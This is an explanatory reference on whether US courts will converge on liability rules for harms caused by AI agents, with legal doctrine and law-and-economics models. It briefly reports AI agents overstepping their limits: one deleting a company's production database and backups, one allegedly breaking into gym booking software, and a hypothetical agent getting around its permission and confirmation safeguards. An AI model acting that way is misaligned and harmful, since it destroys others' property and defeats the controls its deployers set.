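# Will Case Law Converge on Liability for Harms Caused by AI Agents?

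## Who decides liability for AI agents, and what convergence would mean

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps with tools or accounts, without a person approving each step. Companies use agents to buy goods, write code and work inside other firms' computer systems. When an agent causes harm, the victim may sue, and a court then decides which person or company pays. In the United States, state judges make most of these decisions and develop the rules of liability case by case. State courts might settle on common rules, continue to differ from state to state, or keep whatever rules the earliest courts adopted.

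Suppose a furniture maker sets up an AI agent to order its timber. The agent runs on a model that another firm built. An employee tells the agent to clear out duplicate orders. The agent logs in to a sawmill's ordering system through the furniture maker's account and deletes the sawmill's order records for the whole year. The sawmill estimates its loss at $1 million and sues. The firm that built the model is the developer, the furniture maker is the deployer and the employee is the user.

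Real events have come close to this. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of a small software company, PocketOS, with a single call to its cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS had chosen to use the agent, so it was both deployer and victim. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian incident that harmed a stranger. A man wanted a place in a full fitness class, and his agent allegedly broke into the gym's booking software and took another person's place.

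### What the court must decide

The court needs to know whose act the deletion was. Nobody can sue the agent, because software has no legal personality and so cannot own property, owe duties or pay damages. Courts therefore treat what a system did as the act of some person or company, a step lawyers call attribution. A 2026 article in the Solicitors Journal gives the example of *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in which trading software made contracts at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal looked to the programmer's state of mind when writing the program. That approach suits software that follows fixed rules, but it gives little help with the sawmill, since no programmer wrote an instruction to delete a year of orders. Delegation makes attribution harder. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein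 Center, interviewed by Farrar (2026) for *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, points out that one agent may spread a task across thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions.

The court must also choose a standard of liability from tort law, the body of rules on compensation for wrongful harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) sets out the usual elements of each standard.

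Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The sawmill would have to prove that the defendant owed it a duty, breached that duty, and thereby caused an injury that the law recognises, with a connection direct enough that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the harm. It might argue that the furniture maker gave the agent power to delete records when the agent needed only to place orders. Even if that proved a breach, the claim could fail on the injury element, because courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic loss, such as lost revenue, than for injured people or damaged property. The outcome may therefore depend largely on whether a state's judges regard deleted data as damaged property. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne raises the deeper worry that reasonable care may not be able to remove the risk that an agent harms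 third parties. If the furniture maker did everything a careful firm would do and the agent deleted the records anyway, the sawmill could not recover anything in negligence.

Strict liability, which applies regardless of care, would spare the sawmill that problem. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority discussed it in a May 2026 paper on AI agents, by analogy with *Rylands v Fletcher*, the Victorian English case on dangerous things that escape from a person's land. Supporters think it would compensate victims reliably. Critics reply that it treats careful and careless firms alike and may discourage useful agents. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. Another analogy is with animals, where common-law courts generally hold the keeper of a wild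 animal strictly liable, but the keeper of a domesticated one liable only on proof of fault or of knowledge that the animal was dangerous. Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues have similarly proposed sorting AI systems by how risky they are and whether some person or organisation can answer for them.

Product liability is a form of strict liability for commercial sellers. To bring this claim against the model firm, the sawmill would have to show that the firm sold a product, that the product was defective at the time of sale and that the defect caused the injury. Courts disagree about whether software is a "product". Many have confined the term to tangible things, while some have recently extended it to software in certain circumstances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026).

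Employers are also liable for torts that their employees commit in the course of the job, under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics, published a non-binding statement on English law in July 2026 that found the doctrine hard to apply directly to AI systems because they are not persons. The doctrine still applies to human employees. If the employee gave the agent a careless instruction, the furniture maker may be liable for the employee's carelessness, and the court can avoid deciding the agent's legal status.

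Liability rules also determine how the loss is divided. Suppose a jury finds the furniture maker 70 per cent at fault and the model firm 30 per cent, and the furniture maker goes bankrupt. Under joint-and-several liability, the sawmill may collect the whole $1 million from either defendant, so the model firm pays all of it. Without that rule, the model firm owes $300,000 and the sawmill absorbs the rest. Tort reforms in the United States have narrowed joint-and-several liability, according to a Justia primer on the tort system. The furniture maker and the model firm can also shift the loss between themselves through contractual warranties, indemnities and caps, but those clauses do not bind the sawmill, which never signed them.

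### Whose ruling counts

With a few significant exceptions, American tort law is state law, and judges rather than legislators made most of its basic principles. They did so through precedent, the practice of following earlier decisions on the same question. *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, Painter and Mayer, 2025) explains the difference between binding and persuasive precedent. A precedent is binding if it comes from a higher court with authority over the court deciding the case. Any other decision is merely persuasive, meaning that a judge may follow it if its reasoning convinces them. If the sawmill sues in an Ohio state court and the Ohio Supreme Court has already ruled on AI agents, the trial judge must apply that ruling. The judge may consider a Texas ruling on identical facts but doesn't have to follow it.

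A court also gives weight to its own past decisions and departs from them only for reasons beyond disagreement. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the US Supreme Court listed some of the factors it weighs: the quality of the earlier reasoning, how workable the rule has proved, its consistency with related decisions, later developments, and how far people have relied on it. For AI agents, the last two may well conflict, because the technology changes quickly while companies write contracts and buy insurance based on the existing rule.

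State high courts have the final say on questions of state law. The US Supreme Court can review their judgments only on federal questions. An opinion in *Lynum v. Illinois* (1961) explains that if a judgment rests on an adequate and independent state ground, a ruling on the federal issue "could not affect the result". *State Constitutionalism's Fragile Wall* (Sopko, 2026) reviewed twenty years of filings from state courts and found subtle but significant departures from the established limits. Still, if Ohio makes deployers strictly liable and Texas requires proof of negligence, no court can declare one of them wrong.

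Many tort suits nevertheless end up in federal court, typically because the parties come from different states and enough money is at stake. Since *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), federal judges in such cases have applied state substantive law and federal procedure. Bloomberg Government's *A Sleeper Supreme Court Case Opens Door to More Frivolous Suits* describes continuing disputes over where that division falls. A federal court must apply a state's rule even if it thinks the rule unwise. After a federal appeals court favoured a rule for its effect on insider trading, the U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Lehman Brothers v. Schein* (1974) that a state "can make just the opposite her law" unless federal law displaces it.

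The state's high court has usually not ruled on liability for AI agents, so a federal judge has to predict what it would decide. *An Erie Silence* (Shaull, 2019) discusses a case in which a federal court had to decide whether Minnesota would recognise a tort of negligent selection of an independent contractor, because the Minnesota Supreme Court had never expressly adopted it. The sawmill could make a very similar claim, that the furniture maker was careless in choosing this agent for this job.

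Instead of predicting state law, a federal court can certify the question, which means sending it to the state's high court and waiting for an answer. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mckesson v. Doe* (2020) is an example of when this is appropriate. A police officer injured by an object that an unidentified person threw at a protest sued the organiser for negligence. A divided panel of the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit predicted that Louisiana would recognise a duty not to negligently precipitate a third party's crime. The Supreme Court vacated that judgment. It held that the prediction was too uncertain a basis for deciding a constitutional question, and that the appeals court should first have consulted the Louisiana Supreme Court, whose rules, like those of 47 other states, permit certification. Deciding whether a duty exists meant weighing moral, social and economic factors, in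 an area of law "laden with value judgments". In June 2021 the Fifth Circuit certified two questions to Louisiana's court in *Doe v. Mckesson* (2021).

A court deciding whether a firm must guard against the acts of its AI agent faces similar value judgments, so certification seems well suited to the question. But the Supreme Court did not make it compulsory. The Court stressed the constitutional stakes and exceptional circumstances of the case before it, and noted that federal courts seldom certify because doing so makes cases longer and more expensive. Many early rulings on AI agents are therefore likely to be federal courts' predictions of state law, which a state high court can later reject.

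Federal statutes work differently. Suppose the sawmill also sues under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against unauthorised computer access at issue in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over a shopping agent. Federal appeals courts do not bind one another, so two of them can read the statute in opposite ways, which is called a circuit split. The Supreme Court can end the split with one decision. *Rule 10. Considerations Governing Review on Certiorari* (2002 edition) lists conflict between appeals courts among the Court's reasons for taking a case, and *Certiorari in Important Cases* describes conflict as the dominant standard in practice. Review is discretionary, so a split can still last. If Ohio and Texas disagree about negligence, however, only Congress could impose a single rule. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a bipartisan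 group of senators pressed in autumn 2026 for federal liability for makers and users of advanced AI.

### Convergence, fragmentation and lock-in

Convergence means that most of the jurisdictions that have decided a legal question adopt the same rule and keep it. This reference treats a question as converged when at least ten jurisdictions have decided it, at least four-fifths of them have the same rule, and that share has held for ten years. This threshold is the reference's own and has no standing in the legal literature. For example, if thirty states have ruled on whether a deployer is liable for an agent's harmful act without proof of carelessness, at least twenty-four must have the same rule. A state has decided a question when its high court has ruled on it or its legislature has passed a statute that settles it. Federal courts' predictions of state law do not count.

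The law is fragmented if at least ten jurisdictions have decided the issue and, for ten consecutive years, fewer than four-fifths of them have agreed on any one rule. If it has neither converged nor fragmented, it is unsettled.

These numbers are somewhat arbitrary. A simple majority would be too weak a test, because a company selling across the country could still face two rules, each in about half the states. Unanimity would be too strict, because one dissenting state would defeat it. Counting states also gives Wyoming the same weight as California, which makes sense for measuring what judges think but is misleading about which rule most people live under.

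By this test, every question about the sawmill is unsettled. The Solicitors Journal article found no case directly on point, and PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls the question "wide open". Even if ten state high courts ruled by the end of 2030, their rulings could not meet the threshold for convergence before the end of 2040.

Lock-in is the process by which courts keep and copy an early ruling because it came first, whether or not they would have chosen it afresh. It can lead to either convergence or fragmentation. Ohio's high court might rule first and make the furniture maker pay. Courts elsewhere, short of precedents, might then follow Ohio, and within fifteen years the country would have a uniform rule that nobody had seriously re-examined. Alternatively, each state's high court might decide its own first case in its own way, one with a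 sympathetic small sawmill and another with a sawmill that kept no backups. If each court then stood by its ruling out of respect for its own precedent, the law would stay fragmented.

Courts can also converge without lock-in, if one after another weighs the arguments and reaches the same answer. Telling the two apart requires reading the opinions. Lock-in is the more likely explanation where later courts cite the early ruling without arguing for it, where they criticise a rule but keep it, or where states that take up the question late, with no precedent of their own and better knowledge of the technology, choose a different rule. A federal court's prediction of state law can lock in a rule too, if other federal judges adopt it and the state's high court never decides the question.

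### Same outcome, different doctrine

Two courts can agree on who pays and disagree about why. Suppose an Ohio court makes the furniture maker pay because it treats the agent's act as the company's own, and a Pennsylvania court makes it pay because giving the agent power to delete records was careless. Both sawmills collect their $1 million. Now suppose another furniture maker restricted its agent's permissions, tested it and required a person to confirm deletions, but the agent got around these safeguards. The Ohio sawmill would still collect, but the Pennsylvania sawmill probably would not, because its claim depends on the company having been careless.

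Such differences also appear between countries. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court rejected the defence that users can check for themselves, and treated the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". An American plaintiff with a similar complaint might argue that the summary tool was a defective product. Google could lose both cases, but the German reasoning seems to require only that the summaries count as the company's own statements, whether or not the software is defective.

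Counting cases by who won would group Ohio, Pennsylvania and Germany together. The four-fifths threshold counts legal rules instead, so it will show less agreement. A deployer who wants to know whether extra precautions will protect it from liability needs the count of rules.

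## Models in which litigation improves the law

Courts in all fifty states could reach the same rule for AI agents without copying one another if litigation pushed each state's law toward the best available rule. Since the 1970s, some economists have argued that judge-made (common) law tends to work this way. They define the best rule as the efficient one, which minimizes the total cost of accidents, precautions and litigation.

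*Judicial versus "Natural" Selection of Legal Rules* (Miceli 2010) illustrates efficiency with a $100 precaution that removes a one-in-four chance of an accident. The precaution is worth buying if the accident would cost the victim $500, because it saves $125 on average, but not if the accident would cost $300, because it then saves only $75. An efficient liability rule leads people to buy the precaution in the first case and not in the second.

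### Judges who aim at efficiency

The claim that the common law is broadly efficient comes from Richard Posner, a law professor who later became a federal judge. He reached this conclusion in *Economic Analysis of Law* (1973) after intuitively weighing the costs and benefits of many common-law doctrines. He thought judges could do little to change each group's slice of the economic pie, so "they might as well concentrate on increasing its size" (quoted in Miceli 2008, *Legal Change and the Social Value of Lawsuits*). If he were right, judges in Ohio and Texas would be working on the same problem and would often reach the same answer.

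Economists were not convinced, because the explanation depends on judges happening to like efficiency. Rubin (1998), in *Judge Made Law*, also objects to the method. Whether a doctrine is efficient often depends on costs that nobody has measured, so Posner had to guess at them. Economists who study markets can show that competition leads to efficient prices, whatever the sellers intend, without inspecting every price. A theory of efficient common law needed a similar process that would lead to efficient rules whatever judges intend.

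### Litigants who challenge bad rules

The economist Paul Rubin proposed one such model in *Why Is the Common Law Efficient?* (1977). Most disputes settle, and a settlement leaves the law unchanged. Rubin argued that inefficient rules make settlement harder when the parties care about future disputes as well as the present one.

Suppose a state makes the deployer pay whenever its agent deletes a stranger's data, and the rule is inefficient because sawmills can keep backups far more cheaply than furniture makers can supervise agents. The sawmill and the furniture maker both expect many more such disputes with other firms, in which the rule will cost the furniture maker a total of $500,000 and bring the sawmill $200,000. The remaining $300,000 is waste. Each side thinks a court is as likely to keep the rule as to drop it, and a trial costs each of them $50,000. The sawmill collects its $1 million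 if the court keeps the rule and nothing if the court drops it.

At trial the sawmill can expect half of $1.2 million, less its costs, or $550,000. Settling preserves the rule, which is worth $200,000 to the sawmill, so it will accept any payment of $350,000 or more. The furniture maker's expected loss at trial is half of $1.5 million, plus its costs, or $800,000. Settling would leave it under a rule that costs it $500,000, so it will offer at most $300,000. No payment is acceptable to both, so they go to trial over the rule.

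The rule is efficient if the two figures are swapped, so that it costs the furniture maker $200,000 and brings the sawmill $500,000. The sawmill will then accept $200,000 or more and the furniture maker will pay up to $450,000, so they settle and the rule stays in force.

The argument depends on who the litigants are. *Common Law and Statute Law* (Rubin 1982) describes what happens when both sides, neither side, or only one side has a continuing interest in the rule.

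If both sides have a continuing interest in the rule, the law should move toward efficiency. A driver expects few car accidents, but car insurers expect to handle thousands, and an insurer is as likely to cover the victim in the next case as the driver at fault. Businesses that sue one another are in much the same position. If neither side has a continuing interest, nobody litigates to change the rule, and it stays as it is whether or not it is efficient.

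If only one side has a lasting interest in precedent, precedents come to favour that side, whether or not they are efficient. That side can spend more on each case, wait for one with convenient facts, and keep litigating until it wins. Rubin's example is English pollution law. Early in the nineteenth century, both sides in such suits were mostly landowners with similar interests, and victims could easily get remedies. By the end of the century, industrial firms were facing individuals, and the precedents had shifted toward the firms. Rubin doesn't treat this as proof of inefficiency, because the public may have been willing to put up with smoke in return for industry.

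### Bad rules that return to court more often

The legal scholar George Priest, also writing in 1977, dropped the assumption that any litigant cares about future cases. Inefficient rules lead to more and costlier accidents, and so to more disputes with more at stake. Higher stakes make a trial more likely when the two sides disagree about their chances. Courts therefore reconsider inefficient rules more often than efficient ones, even if every litigant goes to court only once. Which disputes reach judgment became a subject of its own after Priest and Klein's 1984 model.

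In 1980, Robert Cooter and Lewis Kornhauser modeled the long-run effect of litigation on legal rules, assuming that judges have no preference for efficient ones. They used a Markov model, in which the chance of moving from one rule to another depends only on the rule now in force. They found that litigation raises the share of efficient rules but, except under special conditions, never eliminates inefficient ones.

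A simplified version in Miceli shows why. Suppose a legal question has two possible rules, one efficient and one inefficient. In each period, parties relitigate the inefficient rule with probability 0.5 and the efficient rule with probability 0.2. When a court reconsiders the question, it picks either rule with equal probability. A state with the efficient rule therefore switches to the inefficient one with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 per period, and a state with the inefficient rule switches to the efficient one with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In the long run, switches in the two directions must balance. If *s* is the share of time that a state spends under the efficient rule, then 0.1*s* = 0.25(1 − *s*), so *s* is about 71 per cent.

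That is better than the 50 per cent that coin-tossing judges would produce, but it still leaves the law far from uniform. Two such states whose courts decide independently would both have the efficient rule 51 per cent of the time and both have the inefficient rule 8 per cent of the time, so they would agree only about 59 per cent of the time. Among fifty such states, about 36 would have the efficient rule at any given moment. Convergence requires forty, and the chance of finding forty or more at a given moment is about 12 per cent. The number would then have to stay at forty or more for ten years while courts kept reopening the question.

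Respect for precedent doesn't change the long-run share of 71 per cent, as long as judges sometimes depart from precedent. If judges keep the existing rule nine times in ten, whatever they think of it, both probabilities of change fall to a tenth of what they were, so their ratio stays the same. But a state that starts with the inefficient rule then takes about twenty periods to cover half the distance to the long-run share, compared with under two if judges ignore precedent.

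Judges may also prefer the inefficient rule. Depoorter and Rubin (2016), in *Judge-Made Law and the Common Law Process*, report Miceli's result that, with the probabilities above, more than 71 per cent of judges would have to favour the inefficient rule before it became the more common one.

The weak point in these models is the assumption that bad rules produce more trials. Miceli compared strict liability with no liability. Strict liability makes potential injurers more careful, so there are fewer accidents. It also gives each victim a better chance of winning, which makes victims less willing to settle, so a larger share of accidents leads to trial. The total number of trials could therefore rise or fall, and a rule that protects victims well could be litigated more often than one that leaves them with nothing. Miceli partly answers this by noting that trials are costly, so a rule that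 generates many of them is to that extent less efficient.

### Biased judges and new facts

Judges in the Cooter and Kornhauser model choose between fixed rules, but real judges more often keep a precedent and add to it by distinguishing the new case. They point to a relevant fact that the earlier case did not involve and hold that the outcome depends on that fact as well. *The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer 2006) models this practice. Judges in the model are biased toward one side or the other, but they also dislike making mistakes and are reluctant to change the law, because doing so takes extra work and invites criticism.

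Their example is a dog that bites a stranger. The dog's aggressiveness and the crowdedness of the place each range from 0 to 1, and the owner ought to have used a leash whenever the two add up to at least 1. Only the dog's temperament comes up in the first case, and the judge holds owners liable if the dog's aggressiveness is above ½. This rule gives the wrong answer in a quarter of all cases. For instance, it excuses the owner of a fairly gentle dog on a packed playground.

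In a later case, a new judge also considers how crowded the place is. The judge keeps the threshold of ½ but holds owners of gentler dogs liable where crowdedness exceeds ¾, and owners of fiercer dogs not liable where it is below ¼. Mistakes fall to an eighth of cases. Courts could refine a rule on AI agents in the same way. The first ruling might depend on how much damage the agent's permissions allowed it to do, and a later one might also consider whether a person had to confirm deletions.

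A biased judge does less good. One who strongly favours dog owners would never hold the owner of a gentler dog liable, and would excuse owners of fiercer dogs anywhere that scores below ½ for crowdedness. The rule would again be wrong in a quarter of cases, and now every mistake would hurt a victim. If missing precautions do more harm than needless ones, the law gets worse. But a judge with the opposite bias is just as likely to get the chance to change the law. Averaged over all sequences of judges, the biases cancel out and the law keeps the extra information, at least when changing the law is easy enough. Gennaioli and Shleifer call this the Cardozo Theorem, after the American judge who wrote that "the eccentricities of judges balance one another".

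The law becomes fully efficient only under much stricter conditions. Every judge must be unbiased, changing the law must take little effort, and the two kinds of mistake must be equally harmful. The last condition matters because the first judge binds later ones. Suppose needless precautions do society three times as much harm as missing ones. The first judge, who hears only about temperament, sensibly sets the threshold at ¾. The best rule using both facts would have started from ½, but the second judge has to keep ¾, so the losses from mistakes are a quarter higher than necessary. Gennaioli and Shleifer had already written in the abstract of a 2005 working paper, *The Evolution of Precedent*, that convergence to efficient rules happens "only under very special circumstances".

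They use "convergence" to mean that a single line of precedent settles, which is narrower than different states reaching the same rule. If Ohio's first judge chose ½ and Texas's chose ¾, both states could add the question of place, then stop changing and keep different rules permanently. When judges think alike and changing a precedent is burdensome, the first ruling stands, an outcome called lock-in. Some disagreement helps, because a judge who dislikes a precedent has a reason to refine it, but very strong disagreement makes the refinements worse.

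Overruling, as opposed to distinguishing, brings in no new facts. In their model it makes the law volatile without improving it.

### Agents that keep changing

In the dog-bite model, the law stops changing when judges run out of relevant facts to consider. Gennaioli and Shleifer note that this requires transactions not to keep changing, but AI agents are still changing. A court that has dealt with permissions and confirmation steps may next have to consider an agent that hands work to subagents, or one that acts for several companies at once, and each of these is a reason to distinguish the earlier case.

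Distinguishing improves the law by letting judges adapt a precedent to new circumstances without discarding it, but it also makes the law less uniform across states. If Ohio's first case is about permissions and Pennsylvania's is about confirmation steps, each court will build on the issue it met first. Rubin describes Kornhauser's result that, except under implausible conditions, the state of the law at any time depends on the order in which a court heard its disputes.

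Convergence in the relitigation models is also slow. Suppose each period lasts five years, which is not long for a question to return to a state's high court. If judges defer to precedent nine times in ten, a state needs about a century to cover half the distance to the long-run share. The efficient rule for today's agents may be the wrong one long before that. A rule that makes sense while agents need close supervision could be wasteful once they rarely make mistakes, and the 71 per cent would then refer to a rule that is no longer efficient. For AI agents, the first rulings and the speed of revision probably matter more than the long-run balance.

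### Repeat players and their opponents

Suits against AI developers closely fit Rubin's one-sided case. A firm whose model runs inside thousands of agents will face the same liability question repeatedly, which makes it a repeat player. The person who lost a place in an Australian fitness class to somebody else's agent will probably never face it again. On Rubin's reasoning, precedents in such suits should increasingly favor developers.

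The economist Jack Hirshleifer made this a general criticism in 1982, arguing that the law will favour whichever party can most easily organise and pay for litigation, regardless of efficiency. Gordon Tullock argued that if spending on lawsuits makes case law efficient, spending on lobbying should make statutes efficient too, which few economists believed. Rubin largely accepted both arguments. He suggested that the older common law looked efficient because it had developed when organising an interest group was expensive, so most litigants were individuals. Cheaper communication later let groups pursue their aims in both courts and legislatures, and the law on AI agents is developing under these later conditions.

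Capture of this kind would be bad for efficiency, but it could produce the convergence that the more benign process cannot. In the relitigation example, suppose that developers, who want the same rule in every state, keep challenging the rule that favours victims, while victims hardly ever challenge the rule that favours developers. If the probabilities of a challenge are 0.5 and 0.05, the developers' rule holds about 91 per cent of the time, so about 45 of the fifty states would have it at any moment. Two independent states would agree about 83 per cent of the time.

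How far litigation improves the law depends on whether there is an organised party on each side. Harmed companies are the most promising candidates for the side opposing developers and deployers. The furniture maker whose agent deleted the sawmill's records could lose its own records to a supplier's agent next month, so neither firm can be sure which rule it will want. Rubin expects litigation to improve the law in this balanced case. Businesses that contract with each other have less need of better case law, because they can write their own terms, as developers and deployers do.

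Insurers could help litigation improve the law, as they do for car accidents, but only if they cover both sides. An insurer that sells liability cover to furniture makers and data-loss cover to sawmills would gain from the rule that keeps total losses low. One that sells only liability cover to AI companies would want its customers to win each case. But Depoorter and Rubin point out that insurers sell more policies in the long run when liability is expensive.

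Plaintiffs' lawyers are repeat players too, and they share information through trade associations. In work with Martin Bailey, Rubin concluded that they had shaped modern American tort law, because they gain from higher awards, uncertainty and costly litigation. They would keep AI developers from winning by default, but they would not push the law toward efficiency. When two organised groups push the law in opposite directions, the result depends on their spending and their luck in court. If plaintiffs' firms are strong in some states and weak in others, the law could remain fragmented.

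William Landes and Posner pointed out a further difficulty with Rubin's mechanism in 1979. Losing a challenge to a bad precedent can strengthen the precedent, so a developer or victim who disliked an entrenched rule might not challenge it. Rubin answers that parties in this position turn to the legislature.

### Which rule is efficient?

Litigation can push states toward the same efficient rule only if there is one, and economists disagree about which rule is efficient for accidents like the sawmill's. Miceli favours negligence because a careful furniture maker then pays nothing, which gives the sawmill a reason to keep backups. Under strict liability the sawmill expects full compensation and has no such reason. But he mentions in a note that under negligence, an injurer who pays nothing when careful may do too much of the risky activity. A railway might run too many trains, even if each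 has every safety device, and a company might run too many well-supervised agents. Under strict liability, the company would have to take into account the losses from all of them.

The choice depends on whether backups or fewer agents would prevent more harm at lower cost, which courts are badly placed to find out. Gillian Hadfield objected in 1992 that existing rules help determine which cases reach court, so judges see a biased sample, and even a judge who wanted efficient rules could not be sure of moving toward them. Mario Rizzo had argued earlier that judges would need too much information. Rubin replied that the same complaint would apply to efficiency in all of economics. That defends the models as economics, but it doesn't help a judge who has to decide how many deletions a confirmation step would have prevented. Priest's mechanism is a better answer because it doesn't require judges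 to know which rule is efficient. But it works only if victims sue more often under the worse rule, and a company that never discovers which agent corrupted its files won't sue under any rule.

There is little evidence that litigation makes the law more efficient. *Rethinking the Efficiency of the Common Law* finds no general trend toward more efficient rules in torts, bankruptcy, patents or corporate law, and treats antitrust as the only exception. The law professor Todd Zywicki accepts that the common law once tended to produce efficient rules, but thinks the incentives of judges and courts explain both that tendency and its later decline better than litigants' choices do. Economists have also tested for convergence directly in state construction cases. Rubin, who began the search for a litigant-driven process, wrote in 1998 that the models had failed to explain why the common law should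 be efficient, though he thought they were still useful for showing where it was likely to be.

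## Which disputes reach judgment

A court can change a rule only when somebody brings it a case and the parties fail to settle. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein described the selection effect, in which the disputes that reach judgment differ systematically from disputes in general because parties do not settle at random. If developers settle the accidents that look worst for them, the first precedents on AI agents will come from the remaining accidents.

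### Cases on a line

Priest and Klein imagined every dispute as a point on a line. In a negligence case, the less care the defendant took, the further to the right the point lies. One fixed point marks the legal standard, and the plaintiff wins if the case lies on or to the right of it and loses otherwise. If the furniture maker let its agent delete anything in the sawmill's system without asking anyone, the case lies far to the right. If the furniture maker allowed the agent only to place orders, and the agent found a way around the restriction, the case lies well to the left.

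Both sides know the standard, but neither knows exactly where their case lies, because logs are incomplete and witnesses disagree. Each side's estimate equals the case's true position plus a random error. The two errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same standard deviation, which measures how large a typical error is. Each side uses its estimate to work out the probability that the plaintiff would win at trial.

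The parties then compare a trial with a settlement. The plaintiff will accept any sum that at least matches its expected damages, minus its trial costs, plus its costs of settling. The defendant will pay up to its own estimate of those damages, plus its trial costs, minus its costs of settling. If the plaintiff's minimum is higher than the defendant's maximum, they go to trial. Rearranging the terms gives the condition for a trial:

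*p* − *d* > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

Here *p* is the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning, *d* is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, *C* is the total cost of a trial, *S* is the total cost of settling and *J* is the damages. Klerman and Lee think it is clear that the parties will go to trial if no settlement amount is acceptable to both. It is less clear that they will always settle when such an amount exists, because the plaintiff has a reason to hide the least it would accept and the defendant has a reason to hide the most it would pay.

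The same disagreement about the facts matters much more in a close case than in a clear one. Suppose the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the standard, and the defendant thinks it lies one standard deviation to the left. They put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50 per cent and 16 per cent, a gap of 34 percentage points. If both placed the case two standard deviations further left, the plaintiff's chance would be about 2 per cent on its own estimate and 0.1 per cent on the defendant's, a gap of only about 2 points. The parties would still disagree about what happened, but they would agree about who would win, so they would settle.

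*Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Klerman, Lee and Liu, 2018) gives the example of a car crash where the speed limit is 30 miles per hour and each side may misjudge the car's speed by about 5. If the driver was doing 50, nobody will seriously dispute that she was speeding. If she was doing 30, the plaintiff may believe it was 35 and the driver may believe it was 25, so each will expect to win.

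Close cases should therefore go to trial more often than clear ones. Because close cases lie on both sides of the standard in roughly equal numbers, Priest and Klein predicted that plaintiffs will tend to win about half of all trials, whatever the law is.

### A developer with more to lose

That prediction assumes that the defendant would lose exactly what the plaintiff would gain. Suppose an AI agent causes $10 million of damage and the victim sues the developer. A trial would cost each side $1 million, and settling would cost each $100,000. The threshold is ($2 million − $0.2 million) / $10 million, or 0.18. If the victim puts its chance of winning at 50 per cent and the developer puts it at 16 per cent, the gap of 0.34 is well above the threshold. The victim wants at least $4.1 million and the developer will pay at most $2.5 million, so they go to trial.

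A developer is usually a repeat player of the kind Rubin described, so a judgment against it may also govern claims by other victims. Suppose losing would cost it $10 million in damages and $20 million on the other claims. Because the total is three times the damages, the developer's estimate is multiplied by three, and the gap falls to 0.50 − (3 × 0.16) = 0.02, which is below the threshold. The developer will pay up to $5.7 million, and the case settles.

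A weaker claim against the same developer still goes to trial. If the victim puts the chance of winning at 40 per cent and the developer puts it at 15 per cent, a gap of 25 percentage points, the victim wants at least $3.1 million and the developer will pay no more than $2.4 million.

With these figures, no case reaches trial if the developer puts the victim's chance of winning above 27 per cent, even if the victim feels certain of winning. If both sides had the same amount at stake, the limit would be 82 per cent. Precedent will therefore tend to come from cases that developers expect to win.

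Rubin's furniture maker also had a large stake in future cases, but it went to trial because the existing rule was already against it and settling would have left that rule in place. AI developers mostly face open legal questions, so a trial could create a rule against them.

The calculation also leaves out what a developer gains from a favourable precedent. If winning would save it $5 million on other claims, it will pay at most $1.5 million to avoid a trial it sees a 16 per cent chance of losing, and the first case goes to trial after all. It would still settle with that victim if it put its chance of losing at 24 per cent or more. Where precedent matters in both directions, a developer has more reason to take its strong cases to trial and to settle its weak ones.

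A judge who rules for the developer on such facts may well be right, but the ruling causes problems when other developers cite it in cases where they were careless. Even if no court extends it that far, it lowers the settlement the next victim can expect, because both sides bargain with the likely result of a trial in mind.

A furniture maker that deploys an AI agent and expects only one such lawsuit in its lifetime has no stake in the rule beyond that case, so deployers' disputes should reach judgment across a broader range of facts than developers' disputes. When a victim sues both companies, the developer can settle its share and leave the furniture maker to fight alone. Courts may therefore develop a fuller law of deployers' liability than of developers' liability, even though developers' decisions affect far more agents.

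### What survives of Priest and Klein

The claim that trials are a non-random sample of disputes has held up well. Klerman and Lee think the best test is a study of medical malpractice by David Studdert and Michelle Mello, who had experts read claim files and judge whether a doctor had made an error. Trials resolved 10 per cent of the claims that involved an error and 23 per cent of those that did not, so parties settled the stronger claims more often. But Klerman, Lee and Eric Helland used confidential closing statements from New York City lawyers and found that settlements closely matched the expected value of awards at trial, which suggests little or no selection in those cases.

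The 50 per cent prediction has done worse, since most studies find that plaintiffs' win rates at trial differ from 50 per cent. Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, proved that under Priest and Klein's assumptions the plaintiffs' win rate approaches one half as the parties' estimates become perfectly accurate. But at that limit nobody would go to trial. Priest and Klein thought American litigation was close to the limit because only about 1 per cent of cases went to trial, and they inferred that the rest settled. They overlooked cases that judges end by ruling on motions, and Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds.

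Priest and Klein also set the trial threshold too high. They put it at about one third because an American plaintiff's lawyer usually takes a third of the winnings. But a client on a simple one-third fee pays that share whether the case settles or goes to trial, so the fee does not make a trial more expensive than a settlement. At that threshold, the developer and the victim in the first example would only just have gone to trial.

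Settlement rates outside the United States are often 20 per cent or lower. Courts there decide a larger share of the cases filed, so their early rulings on AI agents may cover a more typical mix of accidents than American rulings do.

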